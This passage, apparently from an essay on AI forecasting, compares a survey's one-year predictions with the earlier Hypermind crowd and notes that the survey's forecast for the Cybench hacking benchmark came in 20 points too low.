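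The survey doesn't clearly show whether forecasters had learned from 2021, because its participants were predicting one year ahead instead of four, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such a group was unlikely to underestimate progress as the Hypermind crowd had. Even so, its forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, partly because some forecasters thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking.
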